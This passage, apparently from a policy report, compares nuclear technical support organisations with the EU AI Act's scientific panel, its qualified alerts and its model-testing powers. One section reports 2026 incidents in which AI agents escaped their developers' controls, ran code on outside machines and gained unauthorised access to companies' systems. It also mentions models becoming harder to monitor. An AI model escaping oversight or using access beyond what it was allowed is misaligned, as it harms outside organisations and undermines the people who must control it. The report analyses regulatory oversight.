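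The IAEA guide calls for the regulator to be an "intelligent customer", with staff who know enough to recognise a problem, decide whether they need outside help, supervise the work and judge the result. In the example, a regulator with no one who understood emergency cooling would not have known to ask about the generators, and could not have told whether an allowance of 50 °C was cautious or generous. It would have depended on the TSO instead of the operator, which is probably an improvement, but it would have been unable to notice when the TSO was wrong.

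Under the guide, the regulator sets the objective, scope and schedule of the experts' work, but should not inappropriately influence the outcome or let anyone else do so. The experts should take no orders from any organisation about their results. This independence is harder to protect than it looks, because the scope can determine the outcome. If the regulator in the example had asked only whether the operator calculated the temperature correctly for a 30-second delay, the TSO would have had to answer yes.

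### Three organisations with different owners

IRSN, GRS and Bel V all did this kind of work, but they differed in size and in whom they answered to.

| | IRSN (to the end of 2024) | GRS | Bel V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Germany | Belgium |
| Legal form | Public industrial and commercial establishment | Non-profit limited company | Private non-profit foundation |
| Owner or supervisor | Five government ministers | Federal government, inspection associations and two German states | The nuclear regulator, FANC |
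| Staff | About 1,700 full-time equivalents (2023) | 354 (2025) | About 90 (2024) |
| Annual budget or revenue | €307 million (2024) | €47 million (2025) | €12 million (2015) |
| Share of budget spent on research (2015) | 41% | 54% | 10% |
| Relation to the regulator | Separate body that gave ASN technical support | Works for the federal environment ministry and federal offices | Subsidiary to which FANC delegates inspections and safety assessments |

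IRSN had the most distance from the regulator it advised. The French government created it in 2001 under the joint supervision of the ministers for the environment, defence, energy, research and health. This supervision was complicated by the energy minister's additional concern for the country's electricity supply. ASN gave an opinion on the part of IRSN's state grant that paid for its technical support, but did not own or run the institute. The two merged at the start of 2025.

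The German federal government owns 46 percent of GRS. Another 46 percent belongs to the Technische Überwachungs-Vereine (TÜV), private inspection associations that test and certify industrial equipment, often for the companies that use it. Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia own 4 percent each, which gives governments a narrow majority. A junior minister from the federal environment ministry chairs the supervisory board, and the deputy chair runs the energy and systems business of TÜV SÜD Industrie Service. The inspection associations bring engineering experience, but the IAEA guide lists a financial tie to the nuclear industry through a stockholder as a possible conflict of interest. Whether the TÜV stake creates one depends on how much nuclear companies pay the associations, and on whether the supervisory board has any say in technical opinions.

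GRS may have a less obvious conflict of interest because its main clients include both BASE, the federal office that oversees nuclear waste disposal, and BGE, the federal company responsible for finding a site for Germany's waste repository. Both are public bodies, so nobody is buying a favourable opinion with private money. But BGE still wants its proposals to succeed, and GRS would have to keep its work for the two separate.

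Bel V is the closest to its regulator. FANC set it up as a subsidiary in 2007, and five of the seven directors on its board at the end of 2024 came from FANC's own board or management. A management contract defines the tasks that FANC delegates to Bel V and how FANC supervises them. This formal arrangement fits badly with the IAEA's advice that a TSO should be managed as an independent organisation rather than fully controlled by the regulator. TSOs contributed to the IAEA publication and have an interest in their own autonomy, but there is a sound reason for the advice. If FANC's leaders wanted a convenient answer, Bel V's board would be poorly placed to resist them. However, the same closeness may make it easier for Bel V's engineers to raise a problem with the people who can act on it.

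Bel V is also too small to employ specialists and run experiments in every field, so it needs partners. It belongs to the European Technical Safety Organisations Network (ETSON), which GRS, IRSN and Bel V's predecessor founded in 2006 and which now has 15 members and associates. Members have collected good practice in a common Safety Assessment Guide, and they exchange experience and discuss research priorities. They also work for each other's regulators. In 2024, Bel V acted as a TSO for the Dutch authority and supported both ASN and IRSN. This gives regulators in small countries access to more expertise, but a second opinion from another member may come from engineers who learned the same methods.

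### Whether the money makes them dependent

IRSN received €293.6 million in 2023, of which 61 percent came from state grants and 21 percent from a compulsory contribution by nuclear operators, according to its *Rapport financier 2023* (2024). Operators funded a much larger share of the work that mattered most to them, IRSN's support for the regulator. ASN reported that their contribution covered €41.3 million of the €88.4 million IRSN devoted to this work in 2024. EDF, which runs France's nuclear power plants, paid 78 percent of the total contribution that year.

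So the companies under review paid for nearly half of the reviewing. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the contribution worked like a tax. Parliament created it in 2010, partly to pay for the assessment of operators' safety files. EDF could not withhold its €47 million after an unwelcome opinion or give it to a friendlier institute. The danger would be much greater if each operator chose its own reviewer and negotiated the price. EDF could still complain to the government about what IRSN cost, but it could also have done that if taxpayers had funded IRSN entirely.

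Bel V may depend on such payments even more. The IAEA's 2015 data list its funding as entirely private, and that of IRSN and GRS as part public and part private. The money presumably comes mostly from the operators that Bel V inspects. As in France, the important question is whether the operators have any control over how much they pay or who does the work.

Replacing operators' money with a state grant still leaves a technical support organisation open to pressure from the government. The French state owns the nuclear operator EDF and has its own plans for nuclear power. In Germany, federal ministries and offices supplied 82 percent of GRS's revenue in 2025, and the environment ministry buys GRS's advice and chairs its board.

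Public funding can also shrink as a country loses interest in nuclear power. Germany closed its last nuclear power plants in 2023. GRS's staff fell from 399 in 2021 to 354 in 2025, and its revenue has fallen each year since 2022. A regulator would find it harder to replace a team that has maintained a code for twenty years than a committee member hired for a four-year term.

One response is to sell services abroad. Bel V's managers are expanding their international work because they expect most Belgian reactors to close. GRS earned 6.6 percent of its revenue abroad in 2025 and has set itself ten rules for such work. Under these rules, it may assess plants for foreign regulators, using at least the strictest internationally agreed requirements. It works for operators or manufacturers only in exceptional cases and with the permission of the regulator concerned, and it turns down foreign assessments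 that would conflict with its work for the German federal government. The rules are sensible, but GRS could presumably relax them if it needed the income.

Work for a foreign regulator seems the least worrying kind of commercial income, because the client is paying for the same scepticism that the TSO is supposed to show at home. Commercial work is riskier when the TSO also works for operators. French rules required IRSN to separate its expert work for the state from its work for operators, according to the Assemblée nationale. The IAEA says a TSO should not use the same analyses, people, equipment or software for both sides. A TSO that helps the regulator review a new plant must not do any of the applicant's licensing work. An engineer who has analysed something for the regulator should not later do a confirmatory analysis for the company.

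IRSN's commercial income was small, at €28.8 million in 2023. About half came from standard services such as training and dosimetry (measuring workers' radiation doses).

### Research that regulators' experts share with industry

A TSO needs industry's help with its research. Operators have years of records from running plants, and many experiments require test facilities that a single organisation would struggle to pay for. IRSN's research contracts included one for CABRI, an international programme that uses a research reactor to test how nuclear fuel behaves during a sudden surge of power. The IAEA considers it essential for TSOs to join international research projects, because they can share costs, data and expertise. Without such projects, a TSO might be completely independent of the industry but have to rely on an out-of-date code.

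The objection to joint research is that it can make the TSO depend on its partners for income and lead both sides to make the same mistakes. The IAEA guide lists research with other interested parties as a possible conflict of interest, but it also treats an active research programme and access to operators' experience as evidence that an expert organisation is competent. Both points are reasonable, so a regulator needs to take both into account.

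IRSN's income from research contracts gives little cause for alarm. It was €5.5 million in 2023, less than 2 percent of the institute's receipts, and not all of it came from industry. This income is unsteady, however, and had fallen by €4.5 million in a year. The institute could absorb such a loss, but a laboratory that depended on a particular partner for its next experiment might be reluctant to annoy that partner.

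Shared assumptions are a more serious problem than funding, because they can persist even when a TSO's funding creates no conflict of interest. The IAEA admits that the rules against sharing equipment and software are often relaxed in practice. A TSO may have no equally reliable alternative, or no staff with enough experience to use one, so in many areas the regulator's experts and the industry use the same analytical tools and experimental methods. In that case, the IAEA says, different people should at least use them independently.

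The fictional reactor shows why this may not be enough. Suppose that the operator and the TSO both took the heating rate of 8 °C per second from an experiment they had paid for together, and that the experimenters used only new fuel. If older fuel heats by 10 °C per second, both codes underestimate the peak by 60 °C for a 30-second delay, even though their results agree to within 10 °C. The TSO's final figure of 1,114 °C, for a 33-second delay, should have been 1,180 °C, which exceeds the limit once the allowance for uncertainty is added.

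A separate team using the same data would probably catch an arithmetical error but repeat this one. The TSO needs to be able to pay for a test on older fuel even if the operator sees no reason for it. That is a good reason to give a TSO its own research budget and to let its engineers spend some of it on questions that neither the industry nor the regulator has asked.

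## How the EU scientific panel issues a qualified alert

A TSO usually begins an assessment when the regulator asks for one. Members of the EU's scientific panel can also raise a danger without being asked, and they do so formally through a qualified alert. The AI Office has two weeks after receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act.

Article 90 of the AI Act sets out the grounds for an alert and what it must contain. Articles 18 and 19 of the European Commission's implementing regulation cover the panel's vote and the AI Office's response.

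### The two grounds

The panel may send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51. Those conditions determine whether the law treats a model as having systemic risk.

The members need only suspect that a model is dangerous, since proving it would often take information that only the provider has. But the risk must be concrete. An essay arguing that future models might help criminals attack hospitals would not qualify, because it identifies no model and no particular weakness.

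Suppose instead that a panel member who studies cyberattacks tests a model already on sale in the EU. In 7 of 20 attempts, the model breaks into a copy of a booking system that hospitals in nine EU countries use. The member can now identify the model and describe how it failed. Article 90 doesn't define "at Union level", but a threat to hospitals in nine countries presumably qualifies.

The second ground concerns models that may need closer supervision than the AI Office is giving them. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Some providers may not do so. *Recital 113*, which explains this part of the Act and is reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes alerts as a way for the AI Office to learn of such models in addition to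 its own monitoring.

Public information may be enough for an alert of this kind. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the words and word fragments it was trained on). If a company releases a model with 200 billion parameters and mentions in a blog post that it used 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion, or 1.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the threshold of 10^25. The true figure could be lower, because in some designs only a fraction of the parameters are used for each token. But if the company has not notified the Commission, the estimate is a good reason to suspect that it should have.

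Models below the threshold require more judgement. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission can decide that such a model is as capable or influential as those above it, based on criteria such as the size of its training dataset and its number of registered users. An expert who tests many models may notice one that qualifies before an official does.

### Writing and sending the alert

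An alert must give a point of contact at the provider, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons for issuing it. It must also include anything else the panel considers relevant, such as information its members gathered themselves. In the hospital example, the member would describe the 20 attempts, explain why the result matters and attach records of the tests. The alert doesn't have to contain any of the provider's internal documents, which the panel could get only through a separate procedure.

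The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, which the AI Office must provide. Security matters because records of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. The interface must also let the panel correct, modify or withdraw an alert. The panel might withdraw the hospital alert, for instance, if another member found that the copied booking system lacked a security update that every real hospital had installed.

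Under Article 9 of the implementing regulation, the member apparently isn't paid for the time spent writing all this, because the AI Office didn't request the work. The Commission therefore pays members to answer questions its officials already have, although an alert is most useful when it raises a question they haven't thought of.

### Thirty-one votes

An alert requires a decision by "at least a simple majority of the members". The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs 31 votes. Because the majority is of all members rather than of votes cast, being absent or abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

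| Members who vote for or against | Votes needed | Share of those voting |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 31 | 52% |
| 50 | 31 | 62% |
| 40 | 31 | 78% |
| 31 | 31 | 100% |
| 30 or fewer | 31 | Impossible |

Suppose 45 members take part in the decision on the hospital alert. Thirty support it, five oppose it and ten abstain because they don't know enough about cyberattacks. The alert needs 31 votes in favour, so it fails by one.

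Such abstentions seem likely because the European Commission chose members with expertise in fields as different as cyberattacks, risk assessment and measuring computing power. A specialist in computing power might reasonably decline to judge an attack on a hospital, but under the rule, abstaining has the same effect as voting against the alert. The member who proposes an alert therefore has to persuade colleagues in other fields to vote rather than abstain.

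The threshold falls if seats become vacant. With 56 members, for example, an alert would need 29 votes. But a member who steps aside because of a conflict of interest remains a member and apparently still counts towards the total.

The panel's rules of procedure could make absences matter less. The regulation requires them to cover voting "including through silence procedure", in which anyone who doesn't object by a deadline counts as agreeing. If the panel could use this for alerts, members who didn't respond would help an alert to pass. But it is not obvious that silence should count as a decision by a majority, and the provider concerned would have a reason to contest it. Article 18 also lets the panel adopt more specific procedures for alerts, though the words "at least" suggest that these could raise the threshold but not lower it.

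Members who lose the vote cannot add separate comments, as ACRS members can. Even 30 members who see a danger cannot send a minority alert. They could write to the AI Office as individuals, as long as they respected their duty of confidentiality. Officials would probably take a letter from 30 experts seriously, but would have no deadline for dealing with it.

### The case for a high threshold

The European Commission's regulation justifies the majority rule by citing the "possible implications of a qualified alert" for the provider. An alert may lead to an investigation in which a company has to hand over documents or give access to its source code. If news of the alert leaked, customers might leave and investors might sell their shares, even if the AI Office closed the matter two weeks later. Without a high threshold, a few members with strong views about one company could also use repeated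 alerts to put pressure on it.

A majority vote also helps the panel, because the AI Office would find it hard to dismiss a warning from 31 experts as the opinion of a faction. The vote keeps the number of alerts down too, which matters because the office has so few staff.

Much of the harm an alert could do to a company depends on publicity, and the panel sends its alerts confidentially. A mistaken alert that stayed confidential would create some work for the AI Office and perhaps some correspondence for the provider. Rejecting a correct warning by one vote could do much more harm. The provider also has a protection besides the vote, because the AI Office decides what happens after an alert.

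The regulation sets a lower threshold for another step that burdens companies, asking the AI Office to obtain a provider's documents. A third of the members, or 20, can authorise a rapporteur to make that request. The same threshold would seem enough for a confidential alert, perhaps with 31 votes for any alert the panel wanted to make public.

### When the two weeks begin

The AI Office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete alert whether to launch a measure. A measure can be as little as a letter asking the company for documents, so the risk itself may take much longer to deal with.

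The deadline is weaker because it runs from the date the alert is "complete". At any time before its decision, the AI Office may ask for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives. Suppose the panel sends the hospital alert on 2 March. On 13 March, three days before the deadline, the AI Office asks for details of how the member copied the booking system. The member has a full-time job elsewhere and replies on 27 March. The AI Office now has until 10 April, 39 days after the panel sent the alert.

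The regulation doesn't limit how many times the AI Office can do this, and Article 19 provides no penalty for missing the deadline. Officials could keep asking questions to avoid a decision. It is probably more likely that they would ask a sensible question and part-time experts would take a while to answer it, but the delay would be the same.

Article 19 allows the AI Office to ask for information "to substantiate the request", which goes further than checking that an alert has everything on Article 90's list. The panel could still argue that an alert is complete once it has everything on that list. The wording of Article 19 is odd, since an alert isn't a request. The AI Office is also supposed to put its questions to "the requesting member", although the alert comes from the whole panel. Almost the same sentence appears in Article 16, which deals with requests for companies' documents,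 so the drafters may have copied it. In practice, the member who wrote the alert would probably answer the questions.

### What the Commission may do next

Article 19 requires the AI Office to evaluate the alert and reach a decision, but under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers. The panel can therefore make officials consider a danger but can't make them act on it. Some discretion is reasonable because the Commission has to decide which cases deserve its limited staff and has to defend its measures if a company challenges them in court.

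If the AI Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which brings together representatives of the EU's member states. The panel's secretariat chooses the rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures. It must consult the panel's Chair, but it doesn't have to choose anyone who worked on the alert.

In the hospital example, the Commission would probably begin by asking the provider for its own cybersecurity tests. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91* explains that the Commission can request the documents that the law requires a provider to draw up and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.

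The AI Office could also test the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. It can do this to check whether the provider is complying with the law, but only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also do this to investigate the systemic risks of a model that the law classifies as having systemic risk, "in particular following a qualified alert". In this second case, officials don't have to show that the provider's documents were inadequate, so an alert gives them a good argument for starting tests straight away. Panel members might run the tests, with access to the source code or through an API, which lets other software use the model.

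If the evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission could ask the provider to reduce the risk under *Article 93* of the AI Act, for example by blocking certain kinds of cyberattack. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk, which places heavier duties on its provider. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new evidence.

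The rules on designation appear to contain a drafting mistake. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, the Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert on the first ground, a concrete risk. The article doesn't mention alerts on the second ground, that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, although these are the alerts most clearly related to designation. The omission probably makes little practical difference, because the Commission could still designate the model on its own initiative after reading such an alert.

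The Commission can use any of these powers without an alert. An alert warns the AI Office and gives it a deadline to respond.

### Closing an alert without an explanation

If the AI Office decides not to launch any measures, it "shall close" the alert. Article 19 does not expressly require the office to tell the panel why.

The European Commission's regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons for less important refusals. Under Article 16, if the Office refuses to ask a provider for documents on the panel's behalf, it must tell the panel why. It must also report regularly to the AI Board on these requests and its decisions. But if at least 31 experts warn of a danger and the Office does nothing, it doesn't have to tell them why or inform the Board of the alert. Article 19 requires it to inform the Board only when it is about to take measures.

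The AI Office may well give reasons anyway, since its officials work closely with the panel, and the regulation doesn't prevent members from sending a second alert. But they need to know what was wrong with the first one. If the AI Office found the evidence too weak, members could run more tests. If it thought the law didn't cover the model, more tests would be pointless. If it agreed with the panel but had no staff available, members might do better to raise the matter with the AI Board. Copying the duty to give reasons from Article 16 into Article 19 would fix this with little added burden.

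### The loss-of-control incidents of 2026

In July 2026, less than two months after the Commission appointed the panel, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The models were running as agents, programs that carry out a series of actions without a person directing each one. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 agents escaped OpenAI's internal controls, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories. On 1 October, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations whose systems its agents might have accessed.

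Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, according to Faisal. The company said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet when they were supposed to be isolated. In September Google said that one of its Gemini models had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

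The Commission began responding before the panel did. It was discussing cybersecurity with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Virkkunen later told the panel that these went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. They also covered external testing and how providers monitor the use of their models.

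The panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, more than ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. They discussed the loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring newer models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop more capable AI. The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests specifically about the incidents, including questions from panel members. Some press reports do not distinguish these from the August requests. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin.

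The Commission has not said which questions came from the panel. The requests also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. That question may have come from the panel, since the subject was also discussed at the special meeting, but AI Office staff could easily have thought of it themselves.

In mid-November the panel's Chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Vice-Chair, Nicolas Moës, met the Advisory Forum to discuss how the bodies could work together, and the panel's leaders did the same with the AI Board. The full panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, nearly six months after its members were appointed. In the morning, the AI Office described its first enforcement actions and the priorities on which it wanted scientific help, and invited members to propose topics. The European Commission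 reports that the afternoon was for "scoping the panel's initial work" on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

By early December the AI Office was assessing the two companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the office could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information.

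There is no public sign that the panel has issued a qualified alert, about these incidents or anything else. The European Commission's account of the panel's work in the autumn mentions the questions and the meetings but no alert. The panel could still have sent one confidentially, since the regulation's list of documents that the secretariat must publish includes the panel's opinions and recommendations but does not mention alerts by name.

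### Whether the Act covers testing before release

According to Faisal, Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, development and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers incidents that happened during testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, which depends on concepts such as placing a product on the market. This makes it hard to apply to a model that nobody is selling, since the Commission can't withdraw a model that isn't on the market.

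The Commission told Soares that a provider's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. On this view, an escape during a test could show that the provider had assessed the risks badly. According to Faisal, Commission officials look at an incident's effects, so the exemption no longer covers a test once it has harmed people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, also believes the Commission has the powers it needs.

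The lawyers seem to have the better argument about models that nobody outside the company could yet use, because an exemption for testing before release, read literally, doesn't depend on whether the test goes well. The Commission's position still makes practical sense, since a company often knows least about a model's dangers while still testing it.

Their argument is weaker for models already on the market. Faisal names the models in Anthropic's three incidents as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and "an unreleased internal test model", which suggests the first two had been released. If so, tests on them took place after release and may not be exempt.

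The panel can warn about a risk without deciding whether the Act applies, so an alert would not have settled this dispute. The AI Office would still have faced the same legal objection when it tried to use its powers. Experts could have helped with the facts, though. For example, if a company tested a released model with its usual safeguards switched off, experts could advise the AI Office on whether the tested version was still essentially the model on sale.

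### What an alert would have added

Without an alert, the Commission talked to the companies, sent formal requests within a month of gaining its powers, and used the panel's questions when it wanted to know more. The companies had disclosed the main facts themselves, so the panel could probably have told the AI Office little new about what had happened.

An alert wouldn't have sped things up much either. If the panel had sent a complete alert on 10 August, the AI Office would have had until 24 August to decide how to respond, and it sent its first requests that day without an alert.

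A qualified alert would have added the panel's own judgement. The members' questions show what they wanted to find out, but not how dangerous they thought the incidents were. In an alert, they would have had to describe the risk and give their reasons, and at least 31 of them would have had to support it. They could have argued that the AI Office should test the models itself instead of relying on the companies' written answers. If the Commission now decides not to open proceedings, the public will have no statement from the panel to compare with that decision. The AI Office may have heard the members' views in private, but it can more easily forget views that nobody has written down.

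The members may have had a good reason not to send an alert. The AI Office already knew about the incidents and was acting on them, so gathering 31 votes might have seemed a waste of effort. An alert is more valuable when the regulator has missed something. In May, before the panel existed, OpenAI's models escaped from another test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares notes that OpenAI failed to send the Commission a report that the AI Act required. If a panel member heard of such an incident before the AI Office did, an alert could make up for the missing report.

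The Commission planned to rely on alerts to monitor general-purpose models in the year before its enforcement powers began, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. That year began in August 2025. The Commission accepted applications for the panel until the middle of September and appointed its members on 1 June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for the first ten of the twelve months.

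## How AI experts get model information and run tests

In the hospital example, the panel member needed only a customer account because the provider was already selling the model. Nobody outside the company could have made the same 20 attempts on a model still in development, so an expert who sees only published material can rarely contradict what a provider says about such a model. For example, Anthropic found its three incidents of unauthorised access in its own test records, and outsiders who doubt that there were only three cannot check those records.

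Published results can also leave out how many attempts the testers made, which an expert needs to know to judge how strong the evidence is. Suppose a provider reports that its new model could not break into a test network. If the company's testers made only 20 attempts, this is weak evidence, because a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would fail all 20 in about 36 percent of such tests (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36, if the attempts are independent). A criminal who ran the same model 100 times would almost certainly get in at least once. If the testers made 300 attempts, such a model would have less than one chance in a million of failing every time.

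Experts need to know about providers' decisions as well as their measurements. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The taxonomy would help an expert ask why the testers stopped after 20 attempts, but someone would still have to run the remaining 280.

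### Asking for a provider's documents

The panel cannot demand documents itself, but under Article 91(3) of the AI Act (European Commission online edition) it can send the Commission a "duly substantiated request". The Commission may then ask the provider for the information. According to Recital 163, legislators wanted this to support the panel's monitoring and alerts.

Articles 15 to 17 of the European Commission's 2025 regulation on the panel set out the procedure. Only a rapporteur can make a request. The Commission appoints rapporteurs under Article 7, while Article 15 refers to the secretariat, but the panel does not choose its own under either article. At least a third of the members, or 20 of 60, must authorise the request. The rapporteur must then show that a refusal would prevent them from doing their task, and that the request goes no further than the task requires.

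The last condition is awkward because the rapporteur has to describe documents without knowing what the company keeps. The AI Office might reject a request for "all cybersecurity test records" as disproportionate and grant one for the final test report, but that report could leave out the most worrying attempts. Before sending a request, officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which they could use to find out what records exist.

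The AI Office has two weeks to assess whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking account of trade secrets. As with an alert, the two weeks start when the request is complete, so the deadline moves back if officials ask a question. If the AI Office refuses the request, it must tell the panel why. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which sets a separate deadline for the provider.

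Suppose a rapporteur sends a request on 4 May. The AI Office asks a question on 13 May, gets the answer on 20 May and agrees to the request on 3 June. If the Commission writes to the provider that day and gives it three weeks to reply, the documents arrive on 24 June. That is 51 days after the rapporteur's request, and the provider may have replaced the model by then.

Before reading the documents, the rapporteur must also promise to use the information only for the stated purpose and describe how they will keep it confidential. The AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality. Otherwise it gives the rapporteur and the two contributors access for a limited time, which it can extend if they justify the need.

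### Voting on evidence that three members have read

Only three panel members may see the documents. If they find records of a serious danger and propose an alert, it needs 31 votes, and at least 28 of those must come from members who haven't seen the documents.

The experts who read the confidential information can presumably tell their colleagues what they concluded. But Article 13 forbids experts to disclose confidential information acquired through the panel's work, and it makes no exception for other members. A careful colleague might therefore abstain, while another might vote for the alert because the rapporteur has a good reputation. An alert is supposed to reflect the judgement of at least 31 experts, but in such a case 28 of them would be trusting the judgement of the other three.

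The ACRS has less of a problem with company secrets, because its members can discuss them in a closed session before they vote.

The EU has reasons to restrict access more tightly. Its panel is four times the maximum size of the ACRS, and records of a successful cyberattack would be dangerous if they leaked. However, all 60 members have signed a declaration of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The AI Office could let members who intend to vote read the most important pages in a secure room, without taking copies. The Commission would first have to amend Article 17, which reserves access for the rapporteur and contributors.

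The procedure also covers only information that the panel itself has requested, so members have no right under it to read replies that the Commission sought on its own initiative. Panel members supplied questions for the autumn's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the AI Office can decide whether members see the answers unless those requests went through the panel's procedure.

### Testing the model itself

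Article 92 lets the European Commission run new tests beyond those described in a provider's documents. Under the Commission's current text, the AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. The Commission can then request access to the model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine.

In July 2026, two weeks before these powers took effect, the European Commission adopted detailed rules for such evaluations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists several kinds of access, which allow quite different tests.

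| Access to | What a tester could do with it |
|---|---|
| An API | Send the model thousands of requests and record its answers |
| The provider's internal tools | Use the model as employees do, perhaps with fewer safeguards |
| Source code | Read how the provider's software runs and restricts the model |
| Model weights (the numbers that training produces) | Retrain or alter the model to see whether safeguards are hiding an ability |
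| The system's state during use | Inspect and change what the model is working with |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check whether the model can reach outside networks |

The access may include everything the provider gives its own employees, and the provider must remove any restrictions that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection that handles one request a minute. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the testers' activity. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and train the model to pass future tests.

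These strong powers belong to the Commission, not the panel, and there is no public sign that the Commission has used them yet. According to Uuk, three civil-society groups wrote to EU leaders in November, urging the Commission to follow its information requests with the rest of its powers, starting with evaluations.

The Commission can run the tests with its own staff, appoint independent experts through a public call, or hire them under the EU's procurement rules. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The provider may object that an evaluator isn't independent, but the Commission can end the appointment on that ground only if the provider's evidence is unmistakable. Before appointing anyone, the Commission must consider whether their information security is adequate. A specialist testing company probably has adequate security already, but a professor might have to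 borrow a secure laboratory.

A panel member whom the European Commission appoints to test a model may have to give up a panel task. Under Article 7(4) of the Commission's 2025 regulation, the Commission must consider whether the appointment could affect the member's independence in that task. If it could, the Commission relieves the member of the task and gives it to someone else. For example, a rapporteur for an opinion on whether a model's cybersecurity safeguards are adequate would be judging their own tests if the Commission also appointed them to test those safeguards.

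The rule is sensible, but it keeps the member who will soon know the most about the model out of the panel's work. It also applies only to assigned tasks, not votes, so the evaluator could apparently still vote on an alert about the model while having to keep the test results from the other voters.

### Who has the time to run tests

A panel member with a full-time job elsewhere might have time for a few days of testing. A thorough evaluation takes longer, because testers have to build realistic tasks, get around the model's safeguards and repeat their attempts often enough to trust the result.

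The AI Office's safety unit is the most obvious body to do this work. It had about 40 people in September 2026, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In July, a Commission official put the number at 38, with another 34 people in regulation and compliance and 145 in the whole office, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two teams are expected to grow by a total of about 40 people during 2027.

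If all the new posts went to those teams, they would have about 110 people in total. GRS has 354, even though Germany has closed its nuclear power plants. The AI Office's staff also have to read companies' documents and follow up on incidents, so presumably far fewer than 38 can spend months testing one model.

The office was slow to fill its senior scientific posts. In December 2025, Bertuzzi reported that a head of AI safety had taken up a post vacant since June 2024 (*Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, 2025). The search for a lead scientific adviser took even longer. By May 2025 the Commission had received dozens of applications but had not appointed anyone (Kroet, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, 2025). By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose work for the office includes testing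 and evaluating models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

Abate also appears on the Commission's list of panel members, last updated in November. If the list is correct, the AI Office's lead scientific adviser sits on the panel that is supposed to advise the office from outside. The panel's independence rule does not prevent this, because it concerns ties to companies that provide AI.

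The Joint Research Centre (JRC) also tests models. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October the JRC and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, confirmed they were testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so testers can alter it and repeat an experiment as often as they like without asking the company. This is the closest AI testing in the EU has come to a nuclear TSO running its own code.

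The most capable American models are not open-weight, so testers need either the company's consent or the Commission's legal powers. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández. Such offers are useful, but a company can decide what they include and when to withdraw them.

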